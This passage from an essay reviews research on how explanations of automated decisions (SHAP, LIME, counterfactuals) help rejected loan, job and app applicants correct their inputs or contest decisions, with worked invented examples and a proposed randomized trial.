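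Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual explanation with no such limits on either the advice or the people it suits gives no reliable information about how a sufficiently flexible model behaves elsewhere. Any range, however small, is enough for the proof, so the card has to state how wide the range is.

They also designed a card for SHAP, aimed at doctors. Suppose age has a negative attribution for a 43-year-old patient and zero attribution for a 53-year-old. A doctor might conclude that the first patient's predicted risk would rise with age. That can be wrong, because changing the patient's age can also change the attributions of the other features. The card shows the attributions of 50 similar patients, with lines marking the largest and smallest effects of changing age alone. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the attributions to predict what a different age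 would do.

An issuer could fill in the text of such cards automatically from templates. Finding the limits is easy for the German example because it uses a single decision tree, and the issuer can read the conditions for approval directly from the tree. Finding them for a large model would probably take much more computation. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings.

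Their loan card tells the applicant that the bank denied the loan "because you do not have savings", but the calculation shows only that savings would have led to approval. Other changes might have worked too, and another feature might have counted more heavily against her.

### A specimen notice

The invented store could write to the developer as follows, assuming that its records show 62 apps on her account:

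> We rejected version 2.4 of your app because its risk score was 75, and we reject apps that score 30 or more. Two facts raised the score. The app requests access to text messages, and your publisher account has 62 apps, most with few downloads. If you remove only the text message access, the app will score 35, and if only your publisher record changes, it will score 40. We will reject it again in either case. If both change, it will score 10 and we will accept it, as long as it still has a privacy policy. We will use the same scoring rules for any new version you submit before 1 June. If either fact is wrong, you can tell us and we will score the app again.

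In the EU, the store would also have to name the rule that the app broke. It might hesitate to mention the publisher's other apps, because spammers could exploit this. Arunkumar V recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions name every reason or at least say that more than one applies. Saying only that there are several reasons would not tell the developer how to succeed, but it would stop her from removing a useful feature because she thought that was enough. It would also help a lender that lists only four reasons when a fifth would still block approval.

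If the developer can't change her publisher record, the notice should tell her that no change to the app will get it accepted. Such cases may be common in some systems. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of the possible denials with several reasons could not be reversed without changing something like citizenship.

A notice that aims to help an applicant succeed must state:

- the recorded value of each feature it lists
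- whether that value raised or lowered the score
- the score, the threshold and the score after each suggested change
- any other reason that would still block acceptance, or at least that one exists
- what must stay the same for the advice to work, and how long the issuer will honor it

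## Whether people who receive explanations correct their inputs

Even a notice that includes everything on that list changes the outcome only if the applicant understands it and acts on it, and the issuer then accepts the new application. Researchers have studied the earlier steps much more than the later ones. They have asked people which explanations they prefer, tested what people understand, and had them choose changes in imaginary cases. None of these experiments gave SHAP or LIME reasons to people whom a real organisation had rejected and then counted how many changed their inputs and succeeded.

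Even simple tests with people are uncommon. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports that researchers have proposed more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactual explanations since Wachter and colleagues published their idea. It cites a survey of over 100 such methods that found user tests for only 21% of them.

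### Which explanations people prefer

In an early experiment, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) looked at whether people want an explanation to recommend specific actions. For *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, they had 54 people play loan officers and rank three ways of explaining each of 15 lending decisions to the customer. A plain counterfactual explanation gave only the target, such as an income above $42,000 for a customer who earned $30,000. The other two gave the target and added advice that was either general (reduce your total debt) or specific (pay off your car loan).

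Specific advice came first in 49% of the 810 rankings, general advice in 26% and the plain version in 25%. Singh and colleagues added background information to the plain version to make all three about equally long, so people weren't just choosing the longest text.

The preference depended on what the advice was about. The advice for Evan was to change jobs, find a second job or get a promotion, and many participants found it condescending or impolite. One wrote, "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done." A lender might reasonably suggest steps for reducing debt but give only a target for income. But the participants were choosing what to send to someone else, and a rejected borrower might feel differently about either kind of advice.

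An explanation can also be semi-factual, meaning that it describes a change to the inputs that would not change the decision, such as "Even if you asked for a $10k loan, you would still be refused." In the invented store's notice, the semi-factual explanation is that the developer would still get a rejection after removing only the text message access.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) tested whether people want a semi-factual, a statement that a decision would stay the same even if an input changed, to come with a reason. In the paper's example, the short version tells a customer that he could borrow $65,000 and still be approved, and the longer version adds that this is because he has a fair credit score. Fifteen people compared the two versions for 32 loan decisions and chose the one they thought was more useful to the customer. They picked the longer version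 80% of the time for rejections and 69% for approvals.

In a second study, another 15 people compared semi-factuals that had no added reason. They chose the ones that described a larger change in 81% of rejections and 69% of approvals. This makes sense because a borrower who is told she would be refused even $10,000 learns more about her position than one who is told she would be refused slightly less than she asked for.

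Both samples were very small, and in the first study the preferred version was also longer, a difference that Singh and colleagues had taken care to avoid. Aryal and Keane also compared semi-factuals only with each other, so their results don't show whether applicants would prefer semi-factuals to targets they could aim for, or whether they would make better use of semi-factuals.

### What people understand

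People tend to infer more from a SHAP chart than it shows. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine could use the chart to say which features had mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score. Four also thought it showed whether to increase or decrease a feature's value. One said of the features that had lowered the score that "their values were low and we need to increase them," which would be wrong for an applicant who had too many loans.

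People made the reverse mistake with counterfactual explanations. Seven of the nine people assumed that the features in the smallest set of changes had mattered most to the original decision. If a bank told them that a smaller loan would have been approved, they would probably conclude that the size of the loan was the main reason for the rejection. That conclusion may be false, as Barocas and colleagues warned when they defended statements of the main reasons.

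Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. When the nine participants saw several kinds of explanation side by side, they tended to pick a favorite and use it to answer every question. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't solve the problem either, because its answers didn't include why the first explanation couldn't answer the question.

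Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that states what the current explanation cannot show before offering another one. They tested it online with 316 people, half of whom saw SHAP charts. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot's help. The chart contained the answers to four. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

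| Correct answers, SHAP groups | Chart only | Chatbot that states the chart's limits | Chatbot that states the limits and offers another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the chart can answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Questions it cannot answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

With the chart alone, people recognised fewer than three in ten of the questions it couldn't answer. The chatbots did more than teach people to answer "cannot tell" every time, since that would have lowered their scores on the other questions. The other half of the participants saw a chart that shows how the score changes as one feature varies, and with that chart alone they recognised 16.4% of the questions it couldn't answer.

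The best group still got about a third of the unanswerable questions wrong, even after a conversation of about seven minutes in which each person had to ask at least ten questions. Few rejected applicants would go to that much trouble. A lender could include the same warning in its letter, for example that the list doesn't show which way to change a feature or by how much, but the experiment didn't test such a written warning.

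The researchers used a language model to sort the questions that people typed into the chatbots. By their rough count, 77.5% were requests for something that the chart on the screen couldn't provide. Among people with SHAP charts, the most common of these requests was about what to change to get a different outcome.

People understand a counterfactual explanation better when it gives ranges instead of single values. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed 252 people a series of mock loan rejections. Some saw explanations that gave a single value for each feature, such as an income of $1,000, and others saw ranges, such as $1,000 to $1,500. Those who saw ranges answered questions about the lending system more accurately and confidently. Whether the explanation used numbers, sentences or pictures made no significant difference to people's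 understanding.

This is encouraging for the Explanation Cards that Günther and colleagues proposed, since a single value doesn't tell the reader what would happen above or below it. VanNostrand and colleagues generated their ranges with a method that guarantees approval for every combination of values inside them. A lender that only added a margin around a single target would not give applicants that guarantee.

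### Which changes people choose

An applicant may understand what would get her approved and still prefer another way to qualify. Counterfactual explanation methods often look for the smallest total change, after dividing each change by the feature's range to make dollars and credit score points comparable. Suppose an applicant could qualify by either raising her income by 10% of its range or reducing her loan by 15% of its range. The method would recommend raising her income. But if she finds income three times as hard to change as the loan, the difficulty of the raise is 3 × 10 = 30, against 15 for the smaller loan, so she would rather borrow less.

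Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested how well calculations of the easiest route to approval match people's choices. In a pilot study, 20 people imagined that a lender had turned them down and chose between two routes to approval in each of 20 cases. One route involved less total change, and the other was easier according to difficulty weights the researchers had set. People chose the route with less total change about 64% of the time, so the weights predicted only about 36% of choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. One participant, for example, preferred moving from a private employer to a government job over borrowing less.

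In the main study, 41 participants each took part in two interviews of about an hour. In the first, each person made 25 choices, from which the researchers estimated how hard that person found it to change each feature. In the second, participants chose the route favored by their own estimates over the route with the least total change 80.2% of the time.

Many participants also had firm limits on the changes they would consider. One would not consider raising their income by more than 20%, because that would require a new job. Another ruled out any credit score above 780, which would take years of on-time payments to reach.

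Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings into a simple model, in which a person first discards any route that exceeds one of their limits and then takes the easiest of the rest. The model predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly. They acknowledge that this may overstate its accuracy, because they tested it on data from the same study that suggested it.

A lender won't interview every rejected applicant for an hour, but it could ask each one which features they can't change and how far they could change the others, then search for a set of changes within those limits. This would avoid the worst results of using fixed weights, such as the mortgage plan that treated doubling an income as about as hard as getting a small raise. The study doesn't show that applicants would make the changes, because all the loans were imaginary and stating a preference for saving money over changing jobs is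 much easier than doing either.

### When the issuer doesn't know the applicant's circumstances

A lender or employer never knows everything that limits an applicant, and Upadhyay and colleagues included this problem in their experiments. Participants played career counselors helping college students whom a model had rejected for internships. Each résumé listed four skills, rated from zero to five stars. Participants could recommend up to four courses over three semesters, each adding one star to a skill.

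The participants had to get each student accepted as soon as possible, because the students were short of money and could lose their housing. Participants earned a small bonus for each acceptance, which was larger if the student needed fewer semesters. The explanations ignored when the college offered each course. In some tasks, following the explanation took two semesters. In others it took three, although a two-semester plan existed.

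Three experiments, with 100, 100 and 102 participants, each compared a ranked list of the three most important skills with a more detailed explanation. The table gives the result for the detailed explanation first, then the result for the ranked list.

| Detailed explanation | Applications accepted | Average semesters when following the explanation took three | Preferred the detailed explanation |
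|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% vs 77.2% | 2.90 vs 2.47 | 74% |
| Bars showing each skill's importance | 81.0% vs 79.2% | 2.62 vs 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% vs 72.3% | 2.95 vs 2.36 | 75% |

A single counterfactual explanation did not significantly raise the acceptance rate, even though anyone who copied it exactly would have succeeded. It also slowed people down when it didn't fit the course schedule. The averages cover only successful plans, all of which took two or three semesters. An average of 2.90 semesters therefore means that about nine in ten of these plans took three, compared with only about half of those made with the ranked list.

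Showing people two counterfactuals raised acceptance by about 16 percentage points. In further tasks where only one of the two fitted the schedule, people who saw both finished sooner than people with the list (2.13 semesters against 2.34). When neither fitted, they were much slower. Offering several counterfactuals therefore seems to help mainly when at least one suits the applicant.

Upadhyay and colleagues give most weight to speed in the tasks where the explanation and the schedule conflicted, and the ranked list did best on that measure every time. This seems too favorable to the list, because their measure of speed, the average number of semesters, leaves out failures. In the third experiment, people who used the list failed about 28% of the time, compared with 12% for people who saw two counterfactuals. An applicant who would lose a year by failing again might sensibly choose the slower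 plan.

In all three experiments, about three-quarters of participants preferred the more detailed explanation, even when it made no significant difference to acceptance and led to slower plans. This is a reason for caution about the studies by Singh and colleagues and by Aryal and Keane. People liked having explicit numbers, but an issuer that chose its notices by asking customers which they liked could easily choose the wrong ones.

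### Why the ranked list worked

The ranked list did well partly because the model behind the experiments gave each skill a fixed weight per star (0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2). A student who can't fit a second course in the most important skill into two semesters can instead take one course in each of the next two skills, which adds exactly as much (0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8). The participants didn't know these numbers, but they could use the ranking to decide where to look for a substitute. A counterfactual explanation shows one combination that works but gives little help with finding another.

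The list had the same order for every student with the same four skills, because it ranked the model's weights. A weight is how much the score changes per star, whereas SHAP would rank contributions, which also depend on the student's own ratings. For example, if the average is 2.5 stars in each skill, a student with four stars in the most important skill and none in the second gains 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 from the first and loses 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 from the second. A SHAP-based list of reasons for her rejection would include the second skill and leave out the first, even though one more course in the first would help her more.

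The second experiment doesn't test SHAP either. Its bars looked like a typical SHAP or LIME chart, but their lengths showed the model's weights.

The task also favored the list much more than real lending would. Students could improve every skill, and an extra star never counted against them. Cheon and colleagues found that many lists of reasons in credit contain nothing the applicant could change to reverse the decision. A person who receives such a list can't work out a plan from it, however good she is at finding substitutes. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a single counterfactual can be too rigid, but they only weakly support the claim that the reasons in an ordinary rejection notice are enough.

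### What people do after a real rejection

On Reddit, a discussion website, moderators remove posts that break a community's rules and sometimes explain why. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators removed one of their posts. Of these users, 37% did not understand why the post was removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair and to intend to post again. The survey came too soon after the removal to record what users did next.

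In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used a sample of 32 million posts to link removal explanations to each user's later posts and removals. The explanations often taught users the community's norms, and the researchers concluded that educating users instead of punishing them can improve how a community works.

Explanations may also affect people who see them given to others. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) used 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities to match users who had seen an explanation of why someone else's post was removed in June 2022 with similar users who had seen none. Those who had seen an explanation went on to post and interact more.

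This is real behavior on a very large scale, but it differs from a rejected applicant correcting her inputs. Users who post more often may still be posting things that break the rules. Even when a user's later posts stay up, they are new posts, and the moderators haven't reversed their decision about the old one. The explanations also covered rules and norms, so they are closer to the statement of reasons that an app store in the EU must give than to a list of features with weights.

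The studies of later behavior didn't assign explanations at random either. Moderators may explain removals more often to users who seem to have made an honest mistake, and those users might have done better anyway. Matching and similar statistical methods can adjust for recorded differences, such as how often someone posted before, but not for a moderator's impression of a user.

### Why resubmission counts are not enough

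App stores are a better place to look for corrections, because a developer can change the rejected app and submit it again. The store has a record of what it rejected, what the developer changed and what it approved afterward.

Suppose the invented store rejects 1,000 submissions and later approves 300 of them. This would show that many developers succeed after a rejection, but not that the notices helped them. Some would have found the problem by guessing, as Pushbullet's developer did. Others might have complained until the store reversed its decision, or resubmitted the same file and got a more lenient reviewer.

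The figure also depends on whether the store counts rejections or apps. If a developer's app is rejected four times and then approved, the store could report four rejections and one later approval, which looks like a success rate of 25%. The success rate would be 100% if the store counted apps instead.

Comparing the figures before and after a change in the notices would help only a little. If the share of rejected submissions that the store later approved rose from 30% to 40% after it introduced more detailed notices, the notices might be the cause, but the store might also have relaxed a rule that month or received fewer submissions from spammers.

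The credit experiments by Singh, Aryal, VanNostrand, Xuan, Choudhury and their colleagues all used imaginary applications. This is a little surprising, since a lender can look up which reasons it gave an applicant, whether the applicant reapplied and what had changed.

### A trial of rejection notices

To find out whether an explanation helps, an issuer would have to decide at random which rejected applicants receive it. A lender could use three kinds of notice:

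- The standard notice gives the principal reasons in short phrases.
- The SHAP notice gives the same reasons along with each feature's recorded value and attribution.
- The tested-changes notice gives the same reasons and says which changes would lead to approval, or that no feasible change would.

Everyone would receive the legally required reasons, so the lender would vary only what it adds to them. An American lender might also test different reference inputs, since Regulation B leaves that choice partly open. An app store should assign notices by publisher account instead of by app. Otherwise a developer with several rejected apps could receive the most helpful notice for one of them and use it to fix the rest.

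The lender would then record who applied again within, say, a year, which features had changed and whether it approved the new application. It should judge these applicants with the model that rejected them. If it retrained the model partway through, some people would be rejected because the model's criteria had changed, and the lender would mistake that for an effect of the notice. The lender should also separate applicants who corrected an error in the data, such as a mistyped income, from those who changed their circumstances.

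The results have to cover everyone who received a notice, including people who never applied again. These invented figures show why:

| | Standard notice | Tested-changes notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applied again | 400 | 250 |
| Approved the second time | 200 | 175 |
| Rejected the second time | 200 | 75 |
| Approved, as a share of those who applied again | 50% | 70% |
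| Approved, as a share of everyone | 20% | 17.5% |

Among people who applied again, the tested-changes notice looks much better, but fewer people ended up with a loan because more of them gave up. That isn't necessarily a bad result, since the notice also spared 125 people a second rejection. To judge it, the lender would need to know how many of those who gave up could have qualified. Before the trial starts, it could use its model to check whether one change, several changes or no feasible change would get each applicant approved. If most of those who gave up had no feasible way to qualify, the notice saved them wasted effort, but if many could have qualified, it discouraged people who might have gotten a loan.

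The lender should also follow the approved applicants for a year or two to see whether they repay. An app store would similarly check whether the apps it approved went on to break its rules. Otherwise, a notice that taught people to game the model would look like the most successful one in the trial.

If 20% of applicants who receive the standard notice eventually succeed, a trial would need about 2,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 23% at the usual 5% significance threshold. An app store the size of Google Play could run this trial with a small fraction of a year's rejections.

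## What the reasons offer someone who disputes the decision

A lender that advises an applicant on how to qualify is treating the rejection as correct, so the advice gives her little help in contesting it. If the lender tells her that earning $5,000 more would have been enough, she knows what to aim for next year, but she has no evidence of a mistake, because the statement could be true even if the lender had assessed her correctly.

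Researchers have said much less about the evidence an applicant would need to dispute a decision. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) found little in the public submissions they studied about what an explanation should contain to help someone contest a decision. They also warned that a counterfactual explanation is unlikely to give someone enough to contest a decision in court.

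### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the organisation's own standards. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so in one sense a rejection is wrong if the applicant would have repaid. Nobody can check that in advance. In a second sense, a rejection is wrong if the applicant's real chance of repaying was above the lender's threshold:

correct decision: accept if p(x) > t

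actual decision: accept if p̂(x̃) > t

A lender that accepts applicants whose probability of repaying is above a threshold t should compare t with p(x), the probability that someone with the applicant's true features x repays. It actually compares t with p̂(x̃), the model's estimate based on x̃, the values in the lender's records. The two decisions can differ because the records are wrong or because the estimate is. Suppose the threshold is 70%, and 80% of people with the applicant's features repay. If the model estimates her chance at 60% and the lender rejects her, the rejection is wrong, even if she would have defaulted.

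These standards suit most disputes because few reach a court. The applicant usually has to persuade the organisation itself, which should find it hard to defend a decision that breaks its own rule. The standards do not cover people who object to the rule, such as a student who thinks using AI in an exam should not count as cheating.

### When a reason offends common sense

The older argument for explanations is that a strange reason can expose a fault. Freiesleben and colleagues credit the most detailed version to Selbst and Barocas, who argued in 2018 that people must combine an explanation with their own intuitions to challenge a decision with it.

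A hospital model for pneumonia shows the appeal of seeing the reasons behind a prediction. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the hospital's data, but only because they came in sooner and got more intensive treatment. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would find this absurd and know not to send such a patient home on the basis of the prediction.

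Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar oddity in the German credit data. Their model rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks. LIME gave the requested amount a weight of +0.0614, meaning that asking for more money improved the applicant's prospects. When they raised the request to 1,382 marks, the model approved the loan. It is hard to think of a reason to trust someone with 1,382 marks but not with 1,344, so the applicant seems to have a strong complaint.

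### Why an odd reason does not prove the rejection wrong

If the applicant is right that two nearly identical applications should get the same decision, the model has made a mistake about one of them. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 marks, in which case the lender should reject both.

The LIME weight shows even less, because it describes the model's estimates, not its decisions. Suppose a lender requires a 50% chance of repayment. The model estimates one applicant's chance at 40%, or 42% if she asks for a larger loan. Her true chances are 30% and 29%. The model is wrong about the direction of the larger loan's effect, but rejecting her is correct for either loan.

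Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the point with an invented model that uses one feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the person's true chance of a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. The decision threshold is 50%. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, which rises too fast at first and then falls when it should keep rising.

| x | True chance | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
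|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Reject | Reject |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Reject | Accept |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Accept | Accept |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% | Accept | Reject |

The applicant at 0.20 could complain that the model accepts someone very similar at 0.26, but the model is wrong to accept that other person. At both 0.60 and 0.80, LIME would fit the model perfectly and give the same slope of −2, although a higher x should always help. The decision is right at 0.60 and wrong at 0.80, so an applicant cannot tell from the slope whether her own decision was correct.

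If LIME's explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, it therefore shows at most that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case. Even that conclusion requires LIME's formula to fit the model closely enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the feature's term (the feature's weight times its value). Otherwise, the unexpected weight might come from LIME rather than the model.

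The intuition may also be wrong. Lenders have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise similar 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally take on the debt. A very high income can come from irregular self-employment, which may make repayment less likely.

Another kind of explanation, called an anchor, lists conditions that almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases. A simpler model trained on the German data rejected all 83 people in its training set who had a certain checking-account status and wanted a loan for longer than 31.5 months. Someone might object that people with enough savings should get a long loan anyway. If that is right, the model was wrong about the ten of the 83 who had such savings. This helps an applicant only if she has the savings too, and then her savings and the rule about savings would already prove that the lender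 should have accepted her, so the anchor would add little.

The example of the 38 extra marks is extreme, because the researchers searched all the rejected applicants for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. They also let the model grow without limit, and it classified only 68% of new cases correctly. Since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, a lender could have been right slightly more often by approving everyone. The example shows that a correct rejection can come with an odd reason, but not how often this happens. An applicant who discovered that her lender used a model this poor would have good grounds to complain about it, whether or not her own rejection was correct.

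### What an explanation can start

An explanation can be useful without settling a dispute. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision, and they count a decision as contestable if the applicant can get enough evidence for a review. By this standard, the applicant who asked for 1,344 marks should get one, since one of two nearly identical cases was probably decided wrongly and a loan officer could look into which. Using explanations to trigger reviews seems more sensible than treating them as proof or ignoring them.

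A counterfactual explanation can prove more when it involves a feature that the organisation isn't allowed to use. In Huang and Grote's example, the model would have accepted Kenji if he were white, so he has grounds to complain even if the model predicts job performance well. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical objections aside, so their argument doesn't show that explanations are useless against discrimination.

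An applicant who disputes a rejection often needs evidence beyond the explanation. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. To build a case, he would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his disorder caused the poor result and did not affect how well he could do the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to show he could do the work, but another applicant with the same explanation might not.

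An applicant may also need several counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, even if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept a white man with the same application. Testing each feature separately would miss this. Three suspect features can be changed in seven combinations, and ten in 1,023.

### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision. The first comes from other models. Retraining can change both the decision about an applicant and the reasons for it, even if the new model is just as accurate overall. This is called predictive multiplicity. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the model it used, an applicant whom many other models would accept has a serious complaint.

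The researchers measure the disagreement about one person as follows:

estimate = the smaller of (share of models that accept, share that reject)

Suppose a lender trains 20 equally good models, of which 8 accept the applicant and 12 reject her. The estimate is the smaller share, 0.4. If the lender should reject her, 8 models are wrong, and if it should accept her, 12 are. A lender that picked one of the 20 at random therefore had at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong.

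A rejected applicant would learn more from the share of models that accept her than from this estimate, which is not the probability that her rejection was a mistake. If 18 of the 20 models would accept her and the lender happened to use one of the other two, her complaint would look much stronger, but the estimate would fall to 0.1. Even an estimate of zero doesn't prove the decision right, because all 20 models could make the same mistake.

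The calculation assumes that the applicant's recorded values are correct and that the models are a random sample of those the lender might reasonably have used. It tends to understate the disagreement when there are few models.

The amount of disagreement a lender finds also depends on how it produces the models. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* and call the result a conflict ratio. They created artificial data in which the right answer was effectively random for half of the cases, so a good set of models should split evenly on those cases. When they trained 10,000 models on the same data and varied only the settings and random seeds, the models agreed far too often. A set of 200 models, each trained on a different random sample of the data, came much closer to an even split.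 A lender that only changed the seed could therefore report much less disagreement than there really is.

A lender could also dispute which models count as equally good. In these experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one, which classified about 78% of cases correctly. The lender could reasonably object that a model with 68% accuracy is not as good. Even when many models are similarly accurate, they can disagree little. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the problem depends on how far the models' predictions overlap, and that it may be far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests.

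When the models disagree, the applicant's recorded features don't settle the matter, so the best response is for a person to look at more evidence. The disagreement alone doesn't show that the lender should accept her, especially if 12 of the 20 models would reject her. Frohnapfel and colleagues also recommend human oversight for such cases. They would give the ratio to the organisation that uses the system, and they argue that this would help providers comply with the AI Act. Freiesleben and colleagues want the applicant to have it.

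### Wrong records

An applicant whose record contains an error can dispute the decision without challenging the model, but she needs to prove the true value and show that the model would have accepted her with it. The lender could then defend the rejection only by doubting the model it relies on. Freiesleben and colleagues give examples of such errors, including an outdated employment status, duplicate entries in a credit history, and court records that belong to someone with the same name.

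An applicant who disputes a rejection needs to see her recorded values, or she won't know what to correct. She also needs what-if access so she can find out whether a correction would change the decision. What-if access is permission to submit altered inputs to the model and see the resulting decision.

A counterfactual explanation reveals an error in an applicant's records only by luck. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank denies her a mortgage because her recorded debt is too high for her income. The figure could be wrong because of a clerical mistake, a faulty formula or old data. If the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough, she can work out that hers already is. If it instead tells her about another change that would have led to approval, she learns nothing about the error. Huang and Grote suggest asking applicants to confirm their records, which is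 cheaper and much more likely to work.

### Evidence the model never saw

The model may also lack information that would change the decision. A student accused of cheating can show her professor early drafts, handwritten notes or the version history of her essay. A cheating detector that analyzes only the finished essay can't use any of this. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence.

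It can be proved that, with the best possible predictions, using more evidence never increases the expected number of mistakes. For example, suppose 100 applicants look identical to a lender's model, and 40 of them would repay. A lender that approves only applicants with more than a 50% chance of repaying rejects all 100, including the 40 who would have repaid. Now suppose 30 of the 100 have a signed job offer, and 24 of those 30 would repay. If the lender takes the offers into account, it approves the 30 and rejects the other 70. It then approves 6 people who would not repay and rejects 16 who would, so it makes 22 mistakes instead of 40.

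The lender usually has no model that includes new evidence, such as a job offer, so the applicant has to explain why it should change the decision. She will submit only what helps her, and the lender has to allow for that. The lender also can't assume that everyone with a job offer will think to mention it.

An explanation can help someone disputing a decision see which evidence to offer. In an example from Huang and Grote, a health model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that his risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron. He can therefore accept that the model is accurate for most vegans and argue that it's probably wrong about him. To make that argument, he needs a fair amount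 of knowledge about diet and his disorder, which many people in his position would not have.

### An app with someone else's record

The rejected app in the invented store scored 75 because it requests SMS access (S = 1) and its publisher has many low-download apps (M = 1). Suppose the store mistakenly merged another publisher's apps into the developer's file, and M should be 0.

Using an app with no flags as the baseline, SHAP attributes 30 points to the publisher's other apps. It would attribute the same 30 points if the record were true, because it uses the file's contents without checking them. The explanation is faithful in both cases, so it can correctly describe a decision that the store based on false information.

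A reason code such as "publisher history" would give the developer no hint of the error. If the notice said that her account had 62 apps when she had published only four, she would spot the error immediately.

She might expect the store to accept the app once it corrected the error in the file, but the correction would not reverse the decision. With what-if access, she could set M to 0 and see that the score would fall only to 10 + 30 = 40, still above the threshold of 30. If the store rejected only apps that scored 45 or more, the same correction would overturn the rejection.

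The developer should ask for the correction anyway, because the false record would count against every app she submits. With the record corrected, she could also get this app accepted just by dropping the SMS request.

If she wants to keep SMS access, she needs a different argument. The formula gives every app that requests this access the same 30 points, whether the app backs up a user's messages or steals them. She could show the store that her app is a backup tool that can't work without reading messages. This evidence was not among the model's inputs, and a reviewer would have to decide whether it outweighs the score.

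### A right to test the decision

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a legal right to what-if access. A person who received an adverse decision could ask for access within 30 days and submit up to 50 altered copies of her application. The organisation would have to run them through the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the applicant. For each test, she would see the score, its margin of uncertainty and her ranking, but not the model's internal workings.

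A counterfactual explanation also shows the effect of altered inputs, but the organisation chooses which alterations to report, whereas this proposal lets the applicant choose. Stewart illustrates the proposal with Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring model rejects with a score of 0.42 when she needed 0.60.

| Change to Maria's application | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
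| Name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| Older software skills to newer ones | 0.69 |

Maria could appeal because some changes that arguably should not matter would reverse the decision. Under the proposal, she could also appeal if a change moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she was close to the threshold. Three or more tests that fit a known pattern of discrimination would also be grounds for appeal. None of these grounds would reverse the rejection automatically, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

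In Maria's case, the graduation year is strong evidence that the model penalises age. The change of skills is weaker evidence, because an employer may have a good reason to prefer someone who knows newer software. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should be irrelevant and leaves that decision to whoever hears the appeal.

Huang and Grote make a similar proposal, in which the applicant chooses a limited number of tests, but they doubt that most people would know what to test. A patient with a headache knows her habits better than any doctor but may not realise which one is causing it. They therefore suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge help applicants. A case worker could, for example, have prompted Behm to ask about the personality test. To address the same problem, Stewart proposes running 10 to 15 standard tests automatically,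 reporting the results in plain language and funding public testing services.

To support the proposal, Stewart examined 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions and recorded whether the people affected had obtained evidence about the system, such as its inputs or outputs. Among disputes that had ended, these people succeeded in 101 of 109 cases with such evidence and in 1 of 11 without it. In cases with evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no evidence failed.

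These figures only weakly support the idea that access to evidence wins cases. Lawyers prefer cases they can prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence in the first place, as Stewart acknowledges. One person coded all the cases and, in borderline ones, counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier in a strong case. The successes also include large settlements over the pay and employment status of Uber and Lyft drivers, which have little to do with testing an individual rejection.

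Evidence also doesn't help if the law doesn't recognise the complaint. Six cases against online platforms failed despite full access to evidence, because Section 230, a US law, protected the platforms from liability.

### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

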